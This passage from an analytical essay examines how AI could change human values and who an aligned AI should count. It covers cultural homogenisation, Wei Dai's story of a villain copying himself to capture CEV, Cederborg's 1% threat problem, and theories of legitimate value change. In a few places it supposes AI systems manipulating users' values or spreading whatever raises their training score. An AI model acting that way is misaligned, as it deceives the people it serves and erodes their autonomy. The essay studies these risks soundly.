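Experiments can better isolate AI's effect on expression. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked people in India and the United States to write about subjects from their own cultures, such as food and festivals, with or without an AI that suggested how to continue. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mainly by moving the Indians' writing toward American styles. They also led some Indian participants to describe Indian customs as an outsider might.

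Someone who accepts a bland AI-suggested sentence about her favourite festival may still love it just as much. But other people will read that sentence, and later models may learn from it and suggest even blander ones to the next writer. The fears of drift and lock-in are also compatible, because a society's opinions can become more alike while all moving in the same direction.

### Would values drift anyway?

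The economist Robin Hanson has argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. He thinks our distant descendants would probably have values we would find strange or repugnant even if nobody had invented computers. In his view, people who can accept that prospect should explain why they find it intolerable when the descendants are machines or when machines speed up the change. Hanson also argues that human culture is already drifting in harmful directions, because a few large and similar cultures have replaced many small ones, and competition between cultures no longer eliminates bad habits.

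More generally, we should expect values to drift wherever people or other agents differ and some of their habits and desires spread more than others. An AI that perfectly served its users would not stop this, so solving alignment might only delay the day when our successors care about things we would consider worthless. Preventing drift altogether might take a permanent and very strict world government, which could easily be worse than the drift.

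One response is that drift would stop being inevitable once somebody controlled sufficiently powerful AI. Whoever had the computers and the weapons could let people argue about culture and intervene whenever people's values strayed too far. This may be true, but it replaces drift with value lock-in and gives a small group the power that Lewis feared.

Hanson is right that values change without AI. West Germans kept the same political system throughout, yet between 1997 and 2017 they came to favour state provision more in all five areas the survey covered. A plan to prevent every change in human values would have to achieve something that no society has managed and few would want.

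People who think AI makes matters worse usually point first to its speed. About a third of the early convergence between East and West Germans came from old people dying and young people coming of age. At that pace, parents and children have decades to argue about a new value and see where it leads. If the same change took three years, they would have far less time to notice a mistake. But speed can't be the whole objection, because acceptance of same-sex marriage grew quickly in many countries, and most people who welcome that change don't wish it had been much slower.

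The concentration of influence is a stronger reason for concern. Values used to drift under many influences, which often conflicted. Parents contradicted teachers, churches competed for members, and countries could learn from a neighbour's disaster. If a few AI models advise most of the world, the same influence could reach everyone at once, leaving fewer people in a position to object. Hanson's own worry about the loss of cultural variety supports this point, since AI could make the loss worse.

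The most important factor is whose interests decide which values spread. Here too, AI differs from older influences in degree. Factory owners promoted values that made workers punctual, and preachers promoted values that won converts. But both needed people who could live by those values and pass them on to their children, which limited what they could promote for long. An AI system might spread whatever increases a company's revenue or its own training score. Over a few years, neither has to depend on whether people's lives go well. If AI can also do the work and produce the culture, that long-term limit also becomes weaker.

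Studies of whole societies need a comparison group as much as studies of individual users do. Between 2002 and 2017, East Germans became more favourable to the state in four of the five areas, but West Germans moved in the same direction. Without the West German figures, a reader could have mistaken the change for a revival of communist ideas. Studies of AI's effect on values may have no such comparison group.

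## Changing who is counted as humanity

Governments that tried to change a population's values needed decades and only partly succeeded. Changing who belongs to the population can be much quicker, since it doesn't require persuading anyone.

Suppose an AI serves a country of 100 people, each scored from 0 to 10 on how much they value obedience. Sixty score 3 and forty score 8, so the average is 5. If the ruler expels thirty of the people who score 3, the average rises to about 5.9. If he instead admits 100 foreigners who score 8, it rises to 6.5. An AI that averages people's values computes

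V = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where vᵢ is what person i values and wᵢ is the weight the AI gives that person. Propaganda changes the values, while expulsion and immigration change the weights, and V moves either way. CEV looks for agreement rather than an average, but how far a group agrees also depends on who is in it.

### Dr Evil's trillion copies

A very short story by Wei Dai, *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), takes this to an extreme. In 2045 a research institute has built a friendly AI and will start CEV in a week. Its rival, Dr Evil, can't build his own AI in time, but he can scan a brain and run it on a computer. CEV is supposed to weight all humans equally, and he reasons that an uploaded human is still a human. He therefore decides to upload himself and make a trillion copies. If 8 billion other people are alive, their share of the total weight falls to

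8 billion ÷ (8 billion + 1 trillion) ≈ 0.8%

The AI could read every mind perfectly and still end up serving Dr Evil.

He has a practical problem, which is that his computers can store only a few hundred uploads. He solves it with compression. A trillion identical copies take up hardly more space than one, because the computer can store the mind once and note how many times to repeat it. But the AI might decide that identical copies are all one person. To be safe, Dr Evil gives each copy a different experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have almost everything in common, so they just fit. (To finish within the week he would have to get through about 1.7 million copies a second, which the story passes over.)

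The compression makes it hard to say how many people the archive contains. Giving each of a trillion copies a different label takes about 40 binary digits per copy, so the differences between them could take up as little as five terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If copy number 1 remembers seeing the number 1, copy number 2 the number 2, and so on, the archive could be even smaller, consisting of one mind and a one-line rule. It seems absurd that Dr Evil could outvote humanity by storing one mind and a one-line rule. But if the AI counts the archive as one person, it has to decide when copies do become separate people. Two copies that had lived apart for thirty years, with different friends and different jobs, would have a strong claim to be two people.

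One reply to the story is that the copies are only potentially distinct until somebody runs them for long enough to diverge. If potential people count, everyone else has potential copies too, so Dr Evil gains nothing. This works against the archive, but he could get around it by using more computing time to run the copies until they diverge. Another reply is that any moral theory that depends on counting people is doomed, because minds on computers may one day split and merge as routinely as programs do.

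Other readers doubted that the plan would succeed even if every copy counted, because copies who each wanted to rule the world would also want the others not to, and their wishes would cancel out. That problem would defeat a Dr Evil who wants to rule personally, but not one who only wants the world arranged to his taste. One commenter objected that CEV would study how humans make decisions in general and wouldn't need to consult everyone. Yudkowsky, however, described starting from a detailed model of each individual mind. Even an AI that studied only what humans are generally like would need examples, and over 99% of those available would be Dr Evil.

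### Deaths, births and minds made to order

Dr Evil could also change the weights by killing everyone who disagrees with him, as another commenter pointed out. A government that controlled the AI project could get a similar result without killing anyone, by counting only its own citizens or only people it considers sane. CEV itself could also reduce the set of people it counts. Yudkowsky accepted as a real possibility that if 80% of humanity formed one bloc and 20% another, the extrapolated 80% would vote to disenfranchise the rest.

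Birth rates change the weights more slowly, and usually without parents intending it. If two communities start at equal size, couples in one raise two children each, couples in the other raise three, and all the children keep their parents' values, the second community outnumbers the first by five to one after four generations, or roughly a century. Children don't inherit values so reliably, as the gradual convergence of East and West Germans shows, but the direction of the effect is clear.

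Copying could also tilt the result by accident. One reply describes a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits himself into trillions of branches, each checking a different hypothesis, planning to merge them when one finds the answer. If the AI read humanity's minds while he was split, his values would determine the future.

A business is more likely to cause this problem. Uploads may become cheap to run, and several readers expected that people with unusual values would then quickly become the majority. A company that needed a billion digital workers would probably copy a few who were diligent and didn't mind taking orders, or it could design minds that enjoyed taking them. Dr Evil is easy to condemn because he is cheating, but neither way of treating these workers looks fair. If they count equally, the company has filled the population with values it found convenient, to save on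 wages. If they don't count, and they can think and suffer as people do, a billion people have no say in a future they will have to live in.

### Attempts to repair the count

The AI could count only people alive at an earlier date, such as 2000, so that Dr Evil would gain nothing by copying himself in 2045. But some groups also grew at the expense of others between 1900 and 2000, so perhaps the AI should use the population of 1900 instead. The same objection then applies to the century before. One commenter asked why the gains Dr Evil makes for his descendants are less legitimate than all the earlier ones.

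This regress shows that no date is fair, but one could still be useful. Another commenter suggested the date when someone first proposed CEV, since nobody could have been trying to manipulate it before then. That would remove the incentive to cheat, but it would also leave out everyone born since. If the date were 2004, when Yudkowsky published his proposal, an AI that ran CEV in 2045 would ignore nearly everyone under 41 and would have to guess at the wishes of many people who had died.

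The AI might instead ignore changes that somebody made on purpose. Critics of this idea pointed out that the Romans destroyed Carthage deliberately, yet nobody proposes counting the missing Carthaginians. A defender answered that the Romans weren't trying to influence an AI, and that societies stop holding very old crimes against anyone. He compared CEV to a will that divides an estate among the living heirs. An heir who murders another heir after the will's author dies usually loses his share, and children born later normally have to split their parent's share.

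The inheritance comparison suggests a rule that Dr Evil's copies would share his single vote. The rule needs a known original for every mind, so it doesn't help with minds that a company designed from scratch. It is also hard on the copies, since one that had lived its own life for thirty years would still have only a trillionth of a vote because of something its original did. Motives are also often mixed. A religious leader may encourage large families both because he loves children and because he wants his faith to be more powerful.

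The writer Scott Alexander suggested that the AI could commit in advance to destroying the copies of anyone who tried this trick. Wei Dai asked whose values would make that a good idea. If the AI serves a population that is 99% Dr Evil, it has no reason to punish him. Alexander agreed he had been wrong. The AI can't be relied on to disqualify cheats once it has counted them, so people have to write a rule excluding them beforehand.

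Copying and killing people would make no difference if the AI consulted every human who could possibly exist. But the AI would need a definition that separates human minds from all other possible minds. Wei Dai considered defining a human as any mind close enough to some typical example. Whoever chose the example could decide the result, and if the AI used the average of all existing humans, Dr Evil's copies would shift the average toward him. Possible people might also agree on nothing, because for every possible mind there is another that wants exactly the opposite. A definition of "human" could exclude these opposites, but only by assuming in advance what humans want.

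Several commenters preferred to give near-copies less weight. One suggestion was to count different hours of experience, so that someone who has lived 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, counts as one person, and a copy with a single hour of its own counts as 1/300,000 of a person. Another was that each additional mind with the same goals should count for a tenth as much as the one before, so that the total never exceeds about 1.11 people.

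| How the AI counts the copies | What a trillion copies are worth | Share left for 8 billion others |
|---|---|---|
| One person each | 1 trillion people | 0.8% |
| By hours of their own, one hour each | 3.3 million people | 99.96% |
| A tenth of the previous copy | 1.11 people | Almost 100% |
| As heirs who share one vote | 1 person | Almost 100% |

Counting hours of experience makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. If Dr Evil could run all the copies for 100 days, and each day was different for each copy, they would match the combined experience of 8 billion people aged about 34.

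The rule that shrinks each copy's weight is much harder to beat, but it also shrinks the weight of ordinary people who agree with each other. Critics noted that the members of a close-knit religion might count as only a handful of people, while somebody with bizarre opinions would keep his full weight. One critic compared the rule to an election in which each party gets one vote, however many supporters it has.

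Dr Evil could also make copies that differ in nearly everything except wanting him in charge. One might love opera and another football. An AI that gives less weight to similar minds will miss what these copies have in common if it compares whole minds. If it compares only what people want on the question being decided, the billions who don't want to become paperclips would count as about one person. That would undermine CEV, which relies on agreement as a sign of what humanity wants.

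A stricter proposal was to start with only adults who were conceived naturally, had no mental illness and had never been copied or uploaded, and to let their extrapolated wishes decide whom to add. Other commenters immediately asked about children, people born through IVF, and who would define mental illness. The proposal would stop Dr Evil, but it would also exclude real people, as a dishonest government would, with no guarantee that they would be added later.

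### Why Arbital counts everyone now alive

Yudkowsky's case for including everyone starts from the idea that he and his enemies could both give that advice and follow it. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who had the skill to build a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would want them to consult the whole world. They would like him to consult only Muslims, but they could hardly expect him to accept that, so they too would want him to consult everyone.

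Arbital defends the same boundary against narrower and wider ones. Consulting only the people who built the AI would be unfair to everyone else. Including other mammals would make permanent a judgement about animals that people might later regret, and the animals' extrapolated wishes could be very strange. If humans would come to care about animals after more thought, humans' extrapolated wishes can protect the animals. According to Arbital, even a small minority who cared strongly enough could probably secure this protection, since most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence.

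Arbital's argument against including the dead is more political. People now alive form a simple group that includes everyone involved in current politics, and the dead can't complain about being left out. Infants and tribes that have never heard of AI can't complain either, but Arbital includes them because they will live in the future that the AI creates, their relatives might be offended, and it seems worse to ignore powerless people who are alive than those who are dead.

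These reasons are sensible, but they don't exclude Dr Evil's copies. If the copies are running when CEV begins, they are alive in whatever sense an upload can be, they will live in the future, and they will certainly complain if they are left out.

A reply on the same page questions whether the group is as natural as Arbital claims, and imagines five people with different rules.

| Person | Whom the AI should count |
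|---|---|
| Alice | Every living person equally |
| Bob | Every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate |
| Carol, who is rich | People in proportion to their present influence |
| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Every human who has ever lived |
| Evelyn, who has many children | The people who would have existed in future generations |

The writer says none of these rules is so obvious that nobody could argue for another. He adds that equal weights may be a poor way to prevent conflict. If the aim is to give nobody a reason to fight over the AI, the rule should give people about as much influence as they could get by fighting. Equal weights would take a lot of influence from researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to stop the project or seize it.

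The reply is right that fairness doesn't single out one rule. Carol's rule may well be easier to put into practice than Alice's. But it would also reward anyone who seized power just before the count, and the ministry that spent twenty years teaching children obedience would get extra weight because it had the power to do that. Equal weights would at least remove that advantage, although they would reward adding people instead.

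Programmers could also exploit the lack of an obvious answer by trying one group after another until they liked the result. Yudkowsky called this gerrymandering, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to favour a party. He would allow programmers about three attempts, which he calculated would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future. He thought anyone who needed more attempts was incompetent.

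Arbital's fallback changes the group according to people's values. If the project's contributors, judged by their extrapolated wishes, would reject the result for all of humanity, the AI starts again and leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore everyone else if it had unchecked power. Dr Evil would fail this test and could not fairly object, because he would have treated others the same way. But the test doesn't consider how people became numerous or got their values, so a billion digital workers designed to be kind, considerate and delighted to obey would pass.

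### How 1% can dictate terms

Even if everyone agrees on whom to count and gives each person equal weight, the rule for combining their wishes can still give a few people most of the power. Thomas Cederborg found an example of this, described in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, in the parliament that Arbital borrowed from Bostrom to settle disagreements.

In this parliament, each person has a delegate who bargains for them. The delegates must bargain as if a proposal with 1% of the votes had a 1% chance of winning, although no lottery takes place. This assumption protects minorities, because otherwise a solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

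Now suppose that 1% of people truly want everyone else to suffer. Give the others a score of 1 for a wonderful future, 0 for nothing at all, and −100 for the worst that the 1% would do to them. Even if the other 99% agree perfectly among themselves, the imagined lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of them. This is slightly worse than nothing. Their delegates would therefore do better to let the 1% have every resource in the universe, in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. The figures of 1% and a hundredfold harm come from Yudkowsky's 2023 note.

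Cederborg's own example is grimmer, because his fanatics believe that heretics deserve punishment and don't want a bribe. They would accept a milder punishment if it were certain. If the worst they could do scored −10,000 for everyone else, the lottery would be worth about −99 to those people. Their delegates would then vote for almost any punishment that scored better than −99, and a worse threat would make them accept even more suffering to avoid it.

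The lottery also lets Dr Evil's plan work with far fewer copies. He needs a trillion to take over 99% of the weight, but about 81 million are enough to make up 1%. If those copies hate everyone else sincerely enough, the other 99% will give him what he asks for.

Perhaps hardly anyone would still want others tortured after learning more and thinking carefully. That would make the outcome much less likely, but the parliament would still reward whoever in the group is most determined to hurt others. Cederborg describes a man who would like everyone else punished but will give this up for extra influence over distant galaxies. The more hateful he is, the more influence he can demand. The parliament also gives far more power to an animal rights campaigner who thinks people who eat meat deserve to be punished than to one who simply opposes suffering, although the two may sound identical in public.

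Cederborg proposes counting a wish about a particular person, Steve, only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approves of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve meets neither condition, so their delegates have nothing to threaten him with. The same rule protects everyone, so it doesn't give Steve special treatment.

This would remove the threat, but it depends on what a wish is about. If a thief steals a woman's car, she wants it back, and the thief wouldn't approve. The AI could treat her wish as being about the car, but a fanatic could just as easily say his wish is about justice. Cederborg thinks this kind of protection is necessary to make an AI safe, but far from enough.

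### A vote can't settle who votes

Political philosophers use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of deciding whom to include. Arrhenius (2004) observes in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that every idea of democracy refers to a people who govern themselves, yet the classic works contain surprisingly little discussion of who these people are. In a later paper, Arrhenius notes that Robert Dahl called this the problem of inclusion, and Robert Goodin called it the problem of "constituting the demos", or forming the group who get to vote.

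Holding a vote doesn't settle who should be counted. Suppose an island has 60 long-standing residents and 40 newcomers and has to decide whether newcomers may vote. All the newcomers and 20 of the residents are in favour. The proposal loses 40 to 20 if only residents vote, but wins 60 to 40 if everyone does. Each electorate votes to keep itself as it is, so neither result shows which electorate was the right one.

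Yudkowsky's plan was to start with the billions of humans alive at the time and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. This allows the group to grow, but it resembles letting the island's residents decide about the newcomers. The plan doesn't help with Dr Evil, whose copies would vote to keep counting copies. One reply to Wei Dai proposed that the extrapolated wishes of a few moral philosophers should set the weighting rules for everyone else. Another commenter sarcastically suggested adding an even smaller group to choose the philosophers.

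Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), warns against treating the choice of who belongs to the people as arbitrary. If democratic theory set no limits on that choice, rulers could draw up the electorate however they liked without violating any democratic principle. The principle in his title would give a vote to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Taken seriously, it would give nearly everybody in the world a vote, even on decisions that a single country now makes alone.

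For a superintelligence, the principle would also have to cover people who don't exist yet. Who is born, how many digital minds companies build, and what all of them want will depend partly on what the AI does. So the AI would have to know its decision before it could work out whom to consult about it, which is another form of Yudkowsky's order-of-evaluation problem.

Some theorists of democracy would limit what any electorate may do instead of searching for the right electorate. On this view, people can form whatever group they like as long as it doesn't harm outsiders. Cederborg's rule about Steve is similar, because it protects him however the others vote. Such limits make it less dangerous to draw the electorate's boundary in the wrong place. But somebody still has to decide whom the limits protect, including whether they cover chimpanzees, digital workers or Dr Evil's copies.

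## Which changes to human values are acceptable

Under Cederborg's rule, the fanatics' wish to punish Steve would count if Steve approved of counting it. Fanatics who controlled a persuasive AI could therefore use it to persuade him to approve. Rules about whose wishes count offer little protection if somebody can change those wishes, so a plan must also specify which changes are acceptable.

The simplest rule, forbidding an AI to influence anyone's values at all, would exclude much of what makes an AI useful, because people's values change through teaching, argument and new experience, and a useful AI supplies all three. A pupil who learns from an AI tutor how traders packed people into slave ships may come to care more about freedom. Von Wendt, who wrote the paperclip story, says his son convinced him that the way people treat animals is wrong, and he is now almost vegan; an AI could have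 made the same case. A retired man who makes friends in Lagos through an AI interpreter may come to care about a city he had never thought about.

The AI couldn't obey the ban by keeping quiet, either. If the tutor leaves out the slave trade, its pupils will grow up with different values than they would have otherwise.

### The value change problem

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* summarizes the researcher Nora Ammann's argument for what she calls the Value Change Problem. The argument has three premises: human values can change, some changes are legitimate while others are not, and AI is increasingly able to affect how values change. If all three are true, the systems that AI designers build might cause illegitimate changes or block legitimate ones.

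Ammann's best argument for the first premise is that people keep encountering things they have never considered. An adult who meets a digital mind for the first time, for example, has to form an attitude to it, and several attitudes would be reasonable. Ammann counts adding or refining a value as a change, as well as replacing one. Someone who took honesty to mean not telling lies might decide that it also rules out misleading silence, or she might instead decide that it permits white lies.

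Critics reply that only the means change. A man who wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest when he finds it empty, but he will still love chocolate. On this view, people's real values are the ones they would never want to change, and everything else serves those. Ammann answers that this theory explains nothing, because one can always invent a deeper value that stayed the same. The love of chocolate serves a love of tasty food, for example, which serves a love of pleasure. The critics may still be right that some values are fixed, but nobody can produce an agreed list of them, so an AI would have to treat most of what people care about as changeable.

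For the second premise, Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps listening to jazz for several weeks until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley starts with no opinion of jazz, but watches one jazz video after another because a recommender keeps offering them, and soon becomes obsessed.

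All three end up with the same harmless taste, so whatever is wrong with Elsa's change must lie in how it came about. Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can rule well and still have taken power by fraud. She suggests that a change is legitimate to the degree that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult then wore down her ability to leave. Finley falls somewhere in between. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but the recommender served a company's revenue and may have encouraged compulsive watching. The classifier that rated Claude.ai conversations for distorted value judgements similarly assessed how a user reached a judgement, not the judgement itself.

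This criterion will sometimes rule out a change that nearly everyone would welcome. Suppose a button would instantly make everybody on Earth peaceful. Ammann would not press it unless it let people direct the change in themselves, because she thinks giving up legitimacy risks something much worse. Her answer would be hard to defend to people in a city under bombardment. The criterion is more convincing as a rule for designers, who can't be sure what their button does, than as a claim about what would be best.

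Blocking legitimate change is the less obvious of the two errors. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who described how turning a value into a number can narrow people's attention. A school that gives grades focuses on what grades measure. Curiosity and wisdom matter as much as before, but teachers and pupils look for them less, and so become less likely to notice what the grades are missing. AI could make this worse by pursuing the number more effectively. A recruiter who reads job applications herself may come across an odd candidate and realise that her firm has been looking for the wrong thing. A system that scores applications against the firm's existing criteria will reject that candidate more reliably than she would have, and the firm won't learn that its criteria were wrong. An assistant that chooses a man's hobbies to fit his recorded tastes can narrow his life in the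 same way, even if its designers only meant to avoid steering him.

Ammann argues that blocking such changes can wrong people. One of her reasons, drawn from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been mistaken about what matters, so they should protect their ability to change their minds again.

Self-determination is a less useful test when the person whose values are changing is a child. A four-year-old doesn't direct her own upbringing and can't leave it, yet most families are nothing like Elsa's cult. Ammann calls her account provisional and says it still has to be checked against cases from parenting and education. This gap is serious because an AI tutor would have much of its influence at that age.

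### Approval before and after

The person's approval might settle which changes are acceptable. Requiring it beforehand would rule out the cult's drugs, but also a good deal of moral progress. Many slave owners would have refused to become people who opposed slavery.

Sometimes nobody can give informed approval to a change in values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people care about in ways they can't properly imagine beforehand. A woman who doesn't want a child may be right given her present values, yet be glad of the child given the values she would have as a mother. Neither set of values is a neutral basis for the decision. She can still consent to having a child, but without much idea of how it will change her.

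Agnes Callard is more hopeful. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people can rationally work toward a value they don't yet have, guided by a partial sense that something good is there. Daniel had only an inkling about jazz, but it gave him a reason to go to the next concert. This suggests a weaker kind of approval, in which someone agrees to start and keeps agreeing to continue. It suits jazz better than parenthood, because people can't try being a parent for a month and then stop. One of Ammann's readers also pointed out that stopping halfway can itself be dangerous, as it is on a hanging bridge.

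Even if people approve each change to their values, they can end up with values they would have rejected at the start. Suppose a woman values obedience at 3 out of 10. She would refuse to move to 8, but she never objects to a change of a single point. An AI could propose a one-point increase five times, get her sincere agreement each time, and leave her at 8.

Approval afterwards proves even less. In a thought experiment from one reply to von Wendt's story, someone hypnotises von Wendt, now almost a vegan, into believing that eating meat is right. He is then glad of the change and thinks he was a fool before. If someone hypnotises him back, he will think the same of his meat-eating self. He approves either way, like the children who grew up with or without artificial companions.

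Approval of a change in values is evidence that the change was good only if people are more likely to approve of good changes than bad ones. Suppose a change is equally likely to be good or bad, and 90% of people approve of good changes afterwards. If 30% approve of bad ones, a person's approval raises the chance that the change was good from 50% to 75%. But if a manipulator can get 90% of people to approve of bad changes too, the chance stays at 50%. Regret is more informative than approval, because a manipulator would normally try to prevent it.

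The respondent said he wouldn't read a blog post if he expected it to change his values, since he saw no difference between that and hypnosis. Von Wendt answered that values come in sets, and that a new value might fit the rest of his set better than the old one. Giving up meat would fit if he already cared about suffering, whereas hypnosis would have to make him eat meat in spite of what he cares about. Checking whether a new value fits is a better test than approval alone because it relies on values that the influence left untouched. But the test fails if someone changes the whole set, as the ministry did with Anna.

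### True information and respect for reason

Another idea is to let an AI tell people anything true and nothing false, but an AI can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Suppose newcomers commit 100 of the 1,000 crimes in a city each year. An AI could tell a resident about all 100 of those crimes, about two a week, and never mention the other 900. She would hear nothing false, but by the end of the year she might be afraid of newcomers or even hate them. Requiring a balanced selection helps, but somebody has to decide what counts as balanced, and that decision depends on values.

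The rule is also too strict. Daniel didn't come to love jazz by learning facts about it. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* turned many readers against slavery, although Harriet Beecher Stowe invented the story.

A broader rule would forbid influence that bypasses people's reason. It would forbid hypnosis and allow novels, at least those that make readers think. But people often change without much reasoning. Someone who joins a new circle of friends may imitate their attitudes at first and later come to hold them sincerely. Forbidding this would condemn a large part of ordinary life, but if the rule allows it, it is hard to see how it could forbid an AI companion whose users gradually pick up the attitudes it expresses.

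The rule also relies on people to filter out bad influence by reasoning, which they did poorly in the experiments on political persuasion. A system that can argue well for almost anything can influence people without bypassing their reason.

### A history the person would not reject

Philosophers have studied similar questions under the name of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by motives that are one's own and that don't come from manipulative or distorting outside forces. It is hard to say which forces distort, because people get most of their values from family, friends and society, and someone who grew up entirely alone would have few values to choose from.

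John Christman proposed in 1991 that we ask whether a person would reject a value if she considered how she acquired it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts like his also require that she not give her approval in circumstances that effectively prevent reflection. This test works well for the jazz lovers. Daniel would look back happily on his weeks of listening. Elsa, once the drugs had worn off and she understood the cult's methods, would probably be horrified.

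It deals less well with the altered Anna, who would look back on her schooling and thank the ministry. The condition about reflection helps if the ministry prevented her from thinking, but the ministry might instead have taught her to think carefully and still value obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges in its notes on autonomy that a life of pure obedience may rest on deeply problematic values even when someone freely embraces it. It adds that people disagree deeply about this. That disagreement makes it awkward for an AI's designers to settle the matter for everyone.

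Alfred Mele puts more weight on how a person's values changed than on what the person thinks of the change. He imagines an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind. One night, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Many people feel that she isn't morally responsible. Harry Frankfurt, by contrast, thought that how someone came to have a desire makes no difference to her responsibility if she is wholeheartedly behind it and it fits well enough with the rest of her mind. By Frankfurt's standard, von Wendt's last man is fully responsible for drinking from the cup.

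Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates four conditions which together mean that a person is not responsible for an action:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do it.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, which she did not consent to and is not responsible for, suddenly and radically changed her values and made the action attractive.
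4. As a result, either she can't bring herself to do anything else, or she could do so only because of other implanted values that are radically unlike her old ones.

Mele is writing about responsibility, and he doesn't claim that these conditions cover every kind of manipulation. But they leave out the cases that matter most for AI. They don't cover gradual change, which a ministry could bring about over twenty years, or a chatbot through nightly conversations. They also don't cover small children, who have no long-standing values that they worked to acquire.

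Another question is whether people need the right kind of history or only need to lack the wrong kind. Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence as an adult with beliefs and values, and can drop any of those values at will. He isn't sure such a being is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she could be responsible for her first action. He therefore requires only that a person not have a history of the wrong kind.

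A company that designed a billion digital workers to enjoy taking orders would easily meet this standard, because the workers would have no earlier values to overwrite. If Athena's values seem to be her own, that is largely because she can drop them, and the company would have a good commercial reason to leave that ability out of its workers.

### Preferences that adapt to what is available

People's values can also change for the worse when nobody is trying to change them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster argued that people often stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing why, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He called the results adaptive preferences. Shen and colleagues list adaptiveness among the reasons preferences are an unreliable guide to what people really want or deserve.

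Suppose a town hands most of its decisions to an AI because it runs the buses and the budget better than the council did. After fifteen years, the residents no longer care about having a say, and they report in a survey that they are content. Nobody lied to them, bypassed their reason or manipulated them in any other way, and they approve of the change. Yet they may have stopped caring only because their opinions no longer affected decisions.

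Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself, as the Stoics did, to want only what one can get, and from learning, which tends to last when circumstances change back. Suppose a man moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city. If he moves back and soon prefers the country again, he was probably just adapting to wherever he lived. If he keeps missing the city, he probably learned something about it. The town could try the same test by giving its residents back their council, although few of them might still know how to run one.

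Adaptation isn't always a loss. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming is better off than one who spends her life missing the track, even if she never decided to change. The town's case is more worrying because its residents gave up their means of changing things, including the arrangement that made them stop caring.

### The case for helping people adjust

Much of the adjustment researchers propose is sensible. In the programme Shen and colleagues call bidirectional alignment, people audit systems already in use and trust each one according to its track record. Shen and colleagues found that researchers had put more effort into explaining particular AI decisions than into teaching people the general skills to question them. A later version of their paper, *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), still names long-term interaction and the modelling of human values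 among the main gaps.

Researchers have rarely studied how people and AI adapt to each other. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews 50 works on people and AI working together. In 23 of them, the experiment was a single encounter and neither side adapted. Only the AI adapted in 8, only people adapted in 12, and both adapted in 7. The review also describes a risk that, as people adapt, repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the distinctive knowledge that made them worth consulting. *Co-Alignment* reports that mutual adaptation made performance in unfamiliar conditions 23% more robust, but this result comes from the same tests on surrogates as its figure for synergy.

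Most of this concerns beliefs, skills and habits, and few people would object to it. But because AI will affect human values, Shen and colleagues also propose forecasting how those values may develop and preparing AI to adapt in advance. This is more troubling, because an AI that prepares for the values it predicts people will have may help to produce them. If it predicts that people will stop minding surveillance by 2040 and starts watching them now, they may well be used to it by then.

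A stronger reason to allow values to change is that some present values are probably wrong. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first generation to build powerful AI were also the first to make no serious moral errors. AI could help people find their mistakes by pointing out where their principles conflict or describing how their choices affect people they will never meet.

Some philosophers think evolution gives us specific reasons to doubt our values. Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate this in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. If you believed baobab trees were native to Australia, and then discovered that someone had given you a pill designed to make you believe it, your belief could still happen to be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural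 selection is like this pill. It favoured whatever values helped our ancestors reproduce, which gives us no reason to think those values are correct.

Some of these arguments challenge particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own interests or species. Others challenge all moral values at once. If the most ambitious version succeeds, an AI would have nothing to align with, because any method for choosing better values would rest on judgements that the argument also undermines.

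Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial. Some critics say they would undermine too many of our other beliefs, and it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what one believes. But Dale and Saad point out that the arguments can affect how confident we should be even if they aren't sound. An AI that used value extrapolation would have to consider how people would react to learning where their values came from. The arguments might also affect who counts, if designers excluded preferences that came from an evolved hostility to outsiders.

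Arguments that a value has an unreliable origin would also be useful to anyone who wanted to remove that value. Dale and Saad imagine training an AI to respond correctly to arguments against favouring one's own species or group. The AI might then go further and reject the conviction that friends and family matter, because tribal instincts helped to produce that too. A persuasive AI could lead its users through the same reasoning. Such arguments, if they work, apply at least as strongly to values that people picked up from a chatbot trained to keep them talking.

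A few people would let humanity move partway toward an AI's goals. One reader of von Wendt's story wouldn't mind making paperclips as long as it harmed no human or AI and didn't use too much energy. People with different tastes often make compromises like this, and they may be reasonable with AI systems too if those systems turn out to have interests that matter. But a compromise requires that both sides be able to refuse, and an AI powerful enough to fill the universe with paperclips would have little need to compromise.

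### Unequal influence and lock-in

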